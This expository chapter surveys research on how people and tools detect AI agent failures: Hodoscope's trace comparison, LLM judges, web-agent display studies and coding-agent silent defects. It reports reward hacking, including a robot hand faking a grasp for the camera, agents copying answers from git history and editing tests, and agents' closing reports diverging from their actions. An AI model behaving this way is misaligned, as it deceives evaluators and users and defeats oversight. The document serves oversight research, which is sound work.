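Even careful reviewers can't catch a fault if the recording leaves out the relevant fact. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgments to train simulated robots. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked closer to what the researchers wanted. A program learned to predict those choices and gave the robot more reward for behavior it predicted people would prefer.

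In one task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand instead learned to move between the camera and the ball, so that on camera it appeared to be holding the ball. The evaluators approved of the clips, and their approval reinforced the behavior. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make distances easier to judge.

More clips from the same camera would not have exposed the trick. The after-action steps would not have helped much either, because a reviewer would have predicted a grasp in step 3 and reported seeing one in step 4.

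The simulator tracked the positions of the hand and the ball, so the missing fact was still available. A second camera would have shown the gap between them. A query tool like ASQ-IT would also have shown it if an expert had defined the condition "the hand is touching the ball" and a reviewer had asked for clips that ended with that condition unmet.

Training made this failure more likely than it would be in an ordinary review. The robot received reward for whatever looked right on the evaluators' screens, so training favored any behavior that exploited the camera angle. A search program selects runs by whether they satisfy a formula, so a poor camera angle would hide a violation only by accident. But if engineers use the reviewers' approvals to train the next version of the agent, training would again favor behavior that looks right to reviewers.

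## Comparing groups of traces to find benchmark cheating

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. On coding benchmarks, automatic tests usually decide whether an agent has succeeded, so the tests serve as the specification. An agent can meet that specification by copying the answer instead of solving the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

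A reviewer may have tens of thousands of recorded actions and no idea what kind of cheating to look for. An LLM judge can read them all, but it may not recognize an unfamiliar trick. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which a coding agent ran `git log`, which lists a project's past changes. The agent was looking for the official fix for the bug it was supposed to repair. The judge called the command "a routine investigation step". It flagged the same action when the researchers described this way of cheating.

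Their tool, Hodoscope, only suggests where to look, and a person makes the judgment. It compares groups of traces, such as those of different models on one benchmark, and highlights actions that are much more common in one group than in the others. Inspect Scout, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, instead scans transcripts for problems that somebody has already described. Hodoscope needs only a record of which group each trace came from, whereas the decision trees for aircraft encounters need labels for safe and failed runs.

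### From traces to a map of actions

Hodoscope works as follows:

1. A program splits each trace into single actions, such as a command or a file edit.
2. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. It leaves out the names of files and projects, so that reading part of a file gets nearly the same summary in any project.
3. A second model turns each summary into a text embedding, here a list of 3,072 numbers.
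4. A method called t-SNE places the summaries on a flat map and tries to keep similar ones close together.
5. The program estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and colors the parts where one group is unusually common.
6. A person clicks on points in the colored parts and reads the original actions, or follows an order that the program suggests.

Write $\hat f_g(p)$ for the density of group $g$ at point $p$ on the map. The program estimates it by placing a small smooth bump on each of the group's actions and averaging the bumps. With $K$ groups, the *density difference* is

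$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat f_{g'}(p)$$

This is the group's density minus the average density of the other groups. In the invented example below, three models perform four kinds of action. Each kind evenly fills its own region of the map, and every region has an area of 1, so a group's density in a region equals the share of the group's actions that fall there.

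| Region of the map | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Density difference for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and editing code | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.56 − 0.68 = −0.12 |
| Running tests | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.24 − 0.28 = −0.04 |
| Reading the project's history | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13 |
| Writing notes | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03 |

Reading the project's history stands out, even though model X reads and edits code four times as often.

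To suggest an order for review, the program repeatedly picks the action $i$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(i) = w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big) \cdot \min_{j \in S} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is the action's place on the map and $S$ is the set of actions already picked, so the second factor is the distance to the nearest of them. The function $w$ maps the largest positive density difference to a weight of 1, a difference of zero to 0.1, and the most negative difference to 0. For model X, the weights are 1 for reading the history, about 0.31 for writing notes, 0.07 for running tests and 0 for reading and editing code.

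The first pick depends on the weight alone, so it comes from the history region. For the second, suppose another history action lies 0.1 units from the first pick, a note lies 2 units away and a test run lies 3 units away. Their scores, weight times distance, are 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, 0.31 × 2 = 0.62 and 0.07 × 3 = 0.21. The reviewer therefore sees the note next, and the second history action ranks below even the test run. This order suits a reviewer who wants to see many kinds of unusual behavior rather than many copies of one.

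### Copied answers in Commit0

The benchmark Commit0 gives an agent a real software project with most of the code removed and asks it to write the missing parts. OpenHands, which makes software for coding agents, had run many models on Commit0 and published the traces. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models and found that one, MiniMax-M2.5, stood out for a cluster of commands that read the project's history. The missing code was still in earlier versions of the project, and the agent found it there and copied it.

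*Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes a simple fix. OpenHands now gives agents a copy of the project without its history, and it ran the benchmark again after making this change.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before (s) | Runtime after (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 | 1,404 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 | 2,947 |
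| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 | 1,079 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 | 1,033 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 | 2,921 |

The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is strong. Its traces show the copying, its score fell by more than half, and it took almost four times as long once it had to write the code itself.

The evidence about the other four models is weaker. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks after the repair and the others each solved two fewer. A drop of two could be ordinary variation between runs. DeepSeek's model also finished faster after the repair, although a model that had been saving time by copying should have slowed down.

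Zhong and colleagues also used Hodoscope to rediscover two known kinds of cheating. On ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass the coding tasks only by cheating, they compared GPT-5's actions with its actions on the original, solvable tasks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, they compared iQuest-Coder-V1 with four other models. An outdated setup had let iQuest-Coder-V1 read future fixes in the projects' histories.

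The researchers did the reviewing themselves. Each discovery took them less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions. But they were experienced at spotting benchmark cheating, and two of them had helped create ImpossibleBench.

### How soon the first hit appears

To measure the effort saved, Zhong and colleagues recorded the position of the first *hit* in the suggested order. A fixed rule defined a hit as a command that read the project's history on Commit0 and SWE-bench, and as an edit to a test file on ImpossibleBench. The table gives average positions over ten trials, each using a random half of the actions.

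| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any use of density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| With a standard clustering method, HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Share of actions that were hits | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

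In random order, the first hit appears about where it would be expected from the share of actions that are hits. If 1.1 percent of actions are hits, a reviewer reading in random order will reach one after about 1 ÷ 0.011 = 91 actions. Hodoscope reached the first hit about 6 times sooner than random order on Commit0, 10 times sooner on SWE-bench and 23 times sooner on ImpossibleBench.

Comparing groups is the main idea behind the tool, but it clearly helped on only one of the three benchmarks. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, starting with the densest parts of the group's own map worked about as well as comparing groups, probably because near-identical commands form a tight cluster. On ImpossibleBench, removing the comparison moved the first hit from position 4 to an average position of 62, though that average is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 72 between trials.

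Spreading the picks across the map without using density did worse than picking at random on all three benchmarks, because it leads reviewers to isolated oddities. The clustering method also couldn't separate a one-off oddity from a repeated behavior, because it ranked actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters. It did worse than Hodoscope even though the researchers had used the known answers to choose its settings.

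Removing the summaries hurt results most on SWE-bench, where the first hit moved from position 3 to position 31. Zhong and colleagues suggest that unsummarized actions may cluster by project instead of by purpose. The quality of the language models made little difference, since models from 2024 worked about as well.

### Seeing a hit and recognizing it

These savings assume that the reviewer recognizes the first hit immediately. That is plausible for an edit to a test file, but less so for `git log`, which programmers use every day. A reviewer who saw it once might reasonably react as the LLM judge did. To recognize the cheating, they would have to know that the project's history contained the answer, or notice the missing code in the command's output. Reviewers in Khanna and colleagues' StarCraft II experiment also missed most of the bugs on their screens.

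A reviewer who passes over the first hit needs to see another. The table shows the average number of hits among the first 20 actions.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 5.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Random | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

On SWE-bench, Hodoscope reached the first hit about ten times sooner than random sampling, but its first 20 actions included less than twice as many hits. This is because it favors variety. A reviewer using the map can click on neighboring points to see more of the same behavior, but has little reason to unless the first one looked suspicious.

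The rules can also miscount. Zhong and colleagues point out that the rules cover only clear-cut cases, so other cheating may appear before the first hit. But the SWE-bench rule counts every `git log` command as a hit, even if the agent ran it for an innocent reason.

Only the researchers used the tool, so the catch rate and false-alarm rate for other people are unknown. A fairer test would give new reviewers a fixed amount of time, assign some to Hodoscope's order and others to a random order, and count how many in each group reported the flaw.

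Once people have found a new kind of cheating, they can describe it to an LLM judge. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to a judge's instructions and measured how often it gave a cheating trace a higher suspicion score than an honest one. The examples raised this rate from 62 to 68 percent for GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, but lowered it from 97 to 93 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. With false alarms limited to 5 percent, the share of cheating traces GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86 to 58 percent. The researchers suggest that the examples may have narrowed what the judge looked for.

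### Choosing a comparison group

Hodoscope works best when the comparison group does not share the unwanted behavior. If all the models had read the project's history equally often, the density difference would have been close to zero. A warehouse owner who compares several robots trained with the same reward could have this problem, because all of them might have learned to push pallets in front of the fire exit. Robots from another manufacturer would make a better comparison.

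ImpossibleBench had an almost ideal comparison group because the same model also attempted similar tasks that it could solve honestly. But an engineer can set up such a comparison only after working out what might provoke cheating.

Earlier versions of the same agent are often easier to get. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied how to find the point in training when a model starts to exploit its reward. They trained a small language model with rewards from an LLM judge and added a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise. In six training runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the researchers could estimate when this began.

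They then tested programs that looked for the change without access to the bias. A program that judged samples from 16 *checkpoints* (saved stages of training) one at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. An AI agent that could compare checkpoints detected it in all six. The agent also had analysis tools and used more than 16 times as many tokens (units of text), so the ability to compare checkpoints may not explain the whole difference.

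Wang and colleagues advise human auditors to choose a suspected shortcut, measure how common it is at a few widely spaced checkpoints, and then read closely around the point where it starts to rise. They advise against reading only the latest high-scoring outputs, because by the end of training a shortcut may appear so often that it looks like the model's normal style. In one run, the model began filling its answers with words related to "empower" at about step 116. A detection agent that mainly compared the first and last checkpoints found the habit but dated it to step 631, the end of training. Wang and colleagues based their advice on watching detection agents like this one and did not test it on human auditors.

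Even a real difference between checkpoints may be hard for people to use. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared early and late training of an agent that plays Diplomacy, a strategy game built on negotiation. They generated descriptions of what had changed, some from written summaries of the games and some from patterns in another language model's internal activity as it read the games. The comparison exposed a case of reward hacking.

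They also tested whether each description helped LLM judges tell early samples from late ones. Only 3 of the 14 descriptions based on summaries did, compared with 26 of the 29 based on groups of related internal patterns. Experts had rated many of the summary-based descriptions as clear and helpful, but in user studies, Yan and colleagues found that most of these were not useful, and that even interesting descriptions of internal patterns could be "worse than useless".

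### Judges that read several traces together

Comparison can help LLM judges too. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a test set of 517 coding conversations, 249 of them free of cheating. An AI agent wrote the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. LLM judges then read the conversations one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

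The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45 percent when it read conversations one at a time and 63 percent when it read them in groups. Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for the cheating conversations and one for the honest ones, each of which combines catches and false alarms. A judge that called every conversation honest would score about 33 percent, so 45 percent is a poor result. Claude Opus 4.5 was very cautious when it read conversations one at a time. Every conversation it flagged contained cheating, but it missed most of the other cheating conversations. Its score rose 34 points when it read them in groups of ten.

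Judges also identified the kind of cheating more accurately when 90 percent of the traces in a group were honest than when 25 percent were. This fits the idea that a good comparison group consists mostly of traces without the behavior. People might benefit less from large groups, because ten conversations of about 26 messages each are a lot to remember at once.

### Rare violations inside ordinary clusters

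A reviewer who reads only a few members of each cluster can miss a rare violation among the rest. This could happen, for example, when a program builds its own categories.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoTraceGT, which automates grounded theory, a method from the social sciences. Language models label the behavior in each trace, sort the labels into categories and revise the categories as more traces arrive. The process stops when new traces add few new categories.

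Across three benchmarks, the program's categories covered 73 to 91 percent of the failure modes that experts had identified by hand. A language model decided which categories matched. Two graduate students checked 100 of its decisions and found it somewhat stricter than they were.

The program was less successful at explaining individual failures. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, its categories covered 74 percent of the experts' failure modes but only 58 percent of their explanations for individual runs. All the runs in this comparison had failed their tasks, whereas an agent that cheats on a benchmark usually appears to succeed.

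When AutoTraceGT finds a possible new category, it prefers to merge it into an existing one. In one set of coding traces, a category for faulty edits grew from 9 members to 84 as it absorbed edits to the wrong file, duplicated code and speculative changes. Suppose that two of the 84 were attempts to tamper with a test (an invented detail). A reviewer who read three members at random would have only a small chance of seeing either one:

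$$1 - \frac{82}{84}\cdot\frac{81}{83}\cdot\frac{80}{82} \approx 0.07$$

If the program chose the three most typical members instead, the chance could be zero, because tampering attempts would probably look different from the ordinary mistakes grouped with them. When Lu and colleagues removed the preference for merging, the program produced 26 categories instead of 20. That might separate some hidden behaviors, but it would not guarantee that two cases get their own category.

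Hodoscope's summaries can hide violations in a similar way. The language model that writes them is instructed not to summarize the content of a command's successful output. If one agent ran `git log` to learn when a bug appeared and another ran it to find the answer, their summaries could be nearly identical. MiniMax-M2.5 read the history so often that these actions formed a dense cluster anyway. A single cheating action would sit among harmless ones, and once the reviewer had seen one of those, the distance term would move its neighbors, including the cheating action, down the review order. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that very rare misbehavior may not form a visible cluster.

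In the warehouse, "moved an obstacle to clear the path" would describe both a robot that pushed a pallet against a wall and one that pushed a pallet in front of the fire exit. The owner could reduce the risk of missing the blocked exit by reading a few unusual traces from each cluster as well as typical ones. Splitting the cluster by where the pallets ended up would work better, if the traces recorded their positions.

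## How the display of a web agent's trace affects error finding

After a tool picks out a trace for review, a person still has to read it and notice what went wrong. How well they do this may depend on how the trace is displayed. Researchers have tested this most directly with *web agents*, which are language-model programs that operate a browser for a user, for example to compare prices or fill a shopping cart.

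*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, Microsoft Research's interface for a web agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The specification was the user's plain-English request. In the second and third studies, participants judged a mix of right and wrong answers without knowing which were which, so the results include catch rates, unlike those from the Bosch and HyperVis experiments.

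### A guessed ticket price

Magentic-UI shows the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions, screenshots of the browser, and a final answer at the end. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan or take over the browser at any time.

| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
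| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These are failures of the person and the agent together. They don't measure how often participants caught errors, because some noticed an error but couldn't fix it.

The aquarium task involved two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, who would visit four times in a year. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six affected participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three reached the right answer. Ticket prices also varied by day, and participants disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents have their own prices. Magentic-UI had prompted one of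 them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

Noticing a problem didn't always lead a participant to reject the result. One saw that the agent was using an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". That participant hardly considered the missing recipe an intent violation, though someone else might have asked the agent to find it.

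Many participants read only the final result, or opened the trace only if the result looked odd. A guessed ticket price produces an ordinary-looking total, which gives these readers no reason to open the trace.

An agent's closing message also leaves out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 coding-agent sessions and found that the message referred to about one action in eleven. Their method matches each statement to at most one action, so a statement that covers five edits counts only once, and many of the omitted actions were probably routine. More worryingly, the further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. A reviewer who reads only the message could therefore miss that the agent departed from its plan.

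### Flowchart, Citation and Specification

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays of a finished run. In all three, clicking an item opened screenshots with the relevant part highlighted.

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation** gave the answer with a short written justification, in which underlined phrases led to the screenshots.
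- **Specification** was a checklist in plain English. It listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, and below that the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes didn't want to bring guests.

The researchers made these displays by hand, based on the agent's own account in the trace. If the agent reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a check mark, even if the report was false.

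Participants judged three answers with each display, two wrong and one right. They could call each answer correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to tell.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Accuracy on all answers | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| Average time per answer (s) | 391 | 390 | 525 |

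The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23. Each display came with its own three tasks, so differences in task difficulty could have produced this ranking. One of the wrong answers shown with Specification was that no gym within 200 meters of Tompkins Square Park, in Manhattan, offered classes before 7 a.m., which many people would doubt with any display. The scoring also differed, because "Too little information" counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with Citation but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. People also spent over two minutes longer per answer with Specification, and might have done better with the other displays if they had taken as long.

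Some participants found it hard to connect Specification's checklist to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for Flowchart and twice for Citation. But one participant ranked Specification first because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other two displays made the result look more certain than it was.

### A sensible plan with a bad step

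When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow logical steps and still get a wrong answer if it carries one out badly, and the plan doesn't show how well it carried out each step.

In an example with invented prices, an adult aquarium ticket costs \$40, a youth ticket costs \$25, the family's two-year-old enters free, and annual passes for the family cost \$300. The agent can't find the youth price and guesses \$30.

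$$\text{Agent's answer: } 4 \times (2 \times 40 + 30) - 300 = 140$$
$$\text{Correct answer: } 4 \times (2 \times 40 + 25) - 300 = 120$$

A flowchart of either calculation would show the same steps: look up the ticket prices, look up the pass price, multiply by four visits, and subtract. A reviewer who asks whether they would have followed those steps will approve both. A checklist that includes "assumes a youth ticket costs \$30" at least shows the reviewer the guess.

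Reviewers do catch some errors by comparing the agent's steps with the ones they would take themselves. One participant rejected an answer about hikes recommended by people with children because the agent had no step for checking whether the people recommending the hikes had children. Reviewers can find missing steps this way, but not steps that the agent carried out badly.

Supporting evidence can similarly mislead reviewers. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because they could find a screenshot for every criterion they thought of. Screenshots show only the pages the agent visited, so they can't show a better answer on a page the agent never opened.

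Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a larger test of plausible reasoning. They gave five groups of 25 people a language model's answers to exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which most participants couldn't solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
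|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is correct | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures support this only weakly. Compared with showing nothing, showing the reasoning trace increased acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, while showing a one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points. People shown arguments both for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a drop of 7 points could easily be chance.

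People's ratings of the traces fit the conclusion better. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers, and 44 percent of those they accepted were wrong. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged more answers correctly overall. This could mean a convincing trace makes people less critical, although people may also call a trace helpful because they already believe the answer.

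### Faster and more confident, with the same catch rate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement now had a green check mark if the agent had apparently met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot. The researchers again prepared the annotations by hand from the agent's account.

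Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. The researchers varied which interface came first and which tasks went with each, so this comparison is much fairer than the one between the three displays.

| | Original trace | Final interface | Effect size ($g$) | 95% interval for $g$ |
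|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer (s) | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The effect size here is *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread of the individual results. For the times and the confidence ratings, it is

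$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n-2) - 1}\right) \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{final}} - \bar{x}_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

where the two $\bar{x}$ are the averages, $s$ is the standard deviation within the two sets of results, and $n$ is the total number of results. The factor in parentheses corrects for small samples. For the times, the difference is −41.2 seconds, the standard deviation is about 61.7 seconds and there are 26 results, so $g$ = 0.97 × (−41.2 ÷ 61.7) = −0.65. The accuracy figure comes from a variant for paired measurements, since every participant used both interfaces.

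By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times follow a bell curve, a value of −0.65 means that a random time with the final interface would be shorter than a random time with the original trace in about 68 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

With so few participants, all three estimates are very uncertain. The interval for the times runs from roughly 95 seconds faster to 7 seconds slower, so even the speed gain could be due to chance. The interval for accuracy includes both a medium-sized loss and a large gain. Only the interval for the confidence ratings excludes zero, and only narrowly. That interval assumes the ratings are independent, although some came from the same person. The researchers also compared several subsets of the data, which makes a striking result by chance more likely.

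The reported averages imply that participants recognized 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 percent) with both the original trace and the final interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers. Participants wrongly rejected two of these with the original trace and none with the final interface.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have raised confidence, since an incorrect claim by the agent could receive one. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which could have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday use, so the catch rate outside the study could be lower than 54 percent.

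*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool that reopens the web pages an agent's answer relied on, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. In one run, the agent had looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A reviewer could see the wrong location highlighted on the page and correct it there.

Fourteen people used HANSEL for half of their tasks and an ordinary display with links and a step-by-step trace for the other half. They took an average of 130 seconds to reach correct answers with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it, and rated their confidence at an average of 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. This measure is stricter than a catch rate because participants had to correct the error as well as notice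 it. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant.

### Displays for runs that last hours

The web runs that Zhang and colleagues analyzed averaged about 12 steps. Coding and research agents can work for hours and leave far longer traces. Three papers from 2026 present tools meant to make such traces easier to read. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues) describes a dashboard for several agents at once, *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues) describes a workspace for reviewing an agent's research, and *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand) describes a tool that draws a coding agent's trace as a graph.

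| Tool | Main display | Participants | What the researchers measured | Catch rate for unwanted behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | Separate tabs for activity, timing, files and commands | 8 | Comprehension, speed of look-up, self-rated workload | Not measured |
| Atlas | A tree of directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected | 14 | Self-rated understanding and workload | Not measured |
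| Graphectory Viewer | A graph of actions, colored by phase of work | 5 | Compression, success at finding set patterns | Not measured |

Participants in the AgentGUI study answered factual questions about two traces, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard. With AgentGUI, they averaged 90 seconds per question and answered 93 percent correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with the dashboard. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. But the questions came with directions to the relevant information, which a reviewer looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have.

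One of the four traces in the study contained unwanted behavior. The agent was supposed to write a prompt to help a model answer medical questions, but it copied the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, against its instructions. The prompt scored 100 percent on the practice questions and 42 percent on the test. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether any participant objected to the copying, though this would have been a good test of the display.

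In the Atlas study, an agent worked on each participant's own research questions for an average of 84 minutes and returned about 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments. Atlas and the comparison display both included the directions the agent had rejected or postponed, but the comparison display presented them in running text. Participants' median rating of how well they understood the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the text. Their median workload was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the text, on a scale of 0 to 20. Suh and colleagues state that these ratings don't show that people verify an agent's work more accurately with Atlas.

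When six of the participants used Atlas freely for about a week, one of them caught a real error. The agent's chat summary suggested that an experiment had run successfully, but the participant saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Smaller decisions may be harder to spot. In Suh and colleagues' earlier interviews, a researcher described discovering by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. A tree of research directions could easily leave out a setting like that.

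Graphectory Viewer compresses traces the most. Across 3,973 traces of coding agents, it reduced the average trace from 35,664 lines to about 35 nodes. It merges repeated actions into one node and hides each action's text until a reviewer clicks the node. Merging shrank the graphs by only about 15 percent on average, so most of the reduction comes from hiding text.

Jyu and colleagues asked five people to find traces with particular features, such as a command the agent repeated at least 20 times. Participants succeeded in 2 of 25 attempts with a plain command-line viewer and in 21 of 25 with the graphs. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. A short program could find most of these features without a reviewer.

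The colors in the graph show whether the agent was locating a bug, changing code or testing a change, but not whether it was doing so honestly. The `git log` commands that exposed the answers on Commit0 would probably have the same color as any other search for a bug.

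## Coding-agent work that passes its checks but is wrong

Programmers who give a task to a coding agent often get back finished code and a report that the tests passed, and then have to decide whether the code does what they asked. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured how often people notice when it doesn't. Its 36 participants, three times as many as in each of the web-agent studies, all used the same display. The researchers planted the faults, so they knew what there was to find.

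### A brief, an agent and a passing check

Each participant did six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. A written brief listed the requirements, and an agent wrote the code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run a set of automatic checks. The code had to pass these checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

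Each round included one task of each kind, in an order that varied between participants:

- The agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- The code had a *silent defect*, meaning that it broke a requirement in the brief but still passed the checks.
- The code had a visible failure. The checks failed, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Code with a silent defect resembles an unwanted witness, such as the run in which the warehouse robot blocks the fire exit. If the checks are the specification, the code satisfies it, but whoever wrote the brief would reject the result. Silent defects should be easier to catch, because the brief stated the requirement that the code breaks, whereas nobody had written down that fire exits must stay clear. But participants received code rather than a run in which it went wrong, so they had to read the code closely or think of an example that would reveal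 the defect.

Coding agents make such mistakes even when researchers don't induce them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces of agents repairing code in two security-focused data sets. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), 101 of 154 patches by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed hidden tests, although the tasks may be harder than ordinary work.

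### From 8 to 75 percent, depending on the defect

Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. (One more attempt produced no usable data.)

| Task | What the faulty code did | Resolved | Average confidence (1 to 5) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFLICTS | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| ATTENDANCE | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
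| EQUIPMENT | Kept a machine's first listed status instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| WAITLIST | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| TAGS | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.8 | 10.1 |
| BILLING | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.5 | 6.1 |

The defect in CONFLICTS was a one-character error, a "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than". Because the range is so wide, the overall figure of 39 percent depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

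More skilled programmers also resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so their figures correspond to about 2 of 12 and 8 of 14 tasks. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They saw the results for their first three solutions between the rounds, so anyone who had missed a defect could learn that passing code might be wrong. One participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped. People reviewing an agent's work outside an experiment rarely get feedback this quickly, so the first round probably better reflects what they would catch.

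### Following a missing refund

The BILLING task shows how a review can fail. The code had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The faulty version left out both cancelled charges and refunds. Whether a test exposes this error depends on what the test includes, as in these invented examples.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
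|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of \$50 | \$50 | \$50 |
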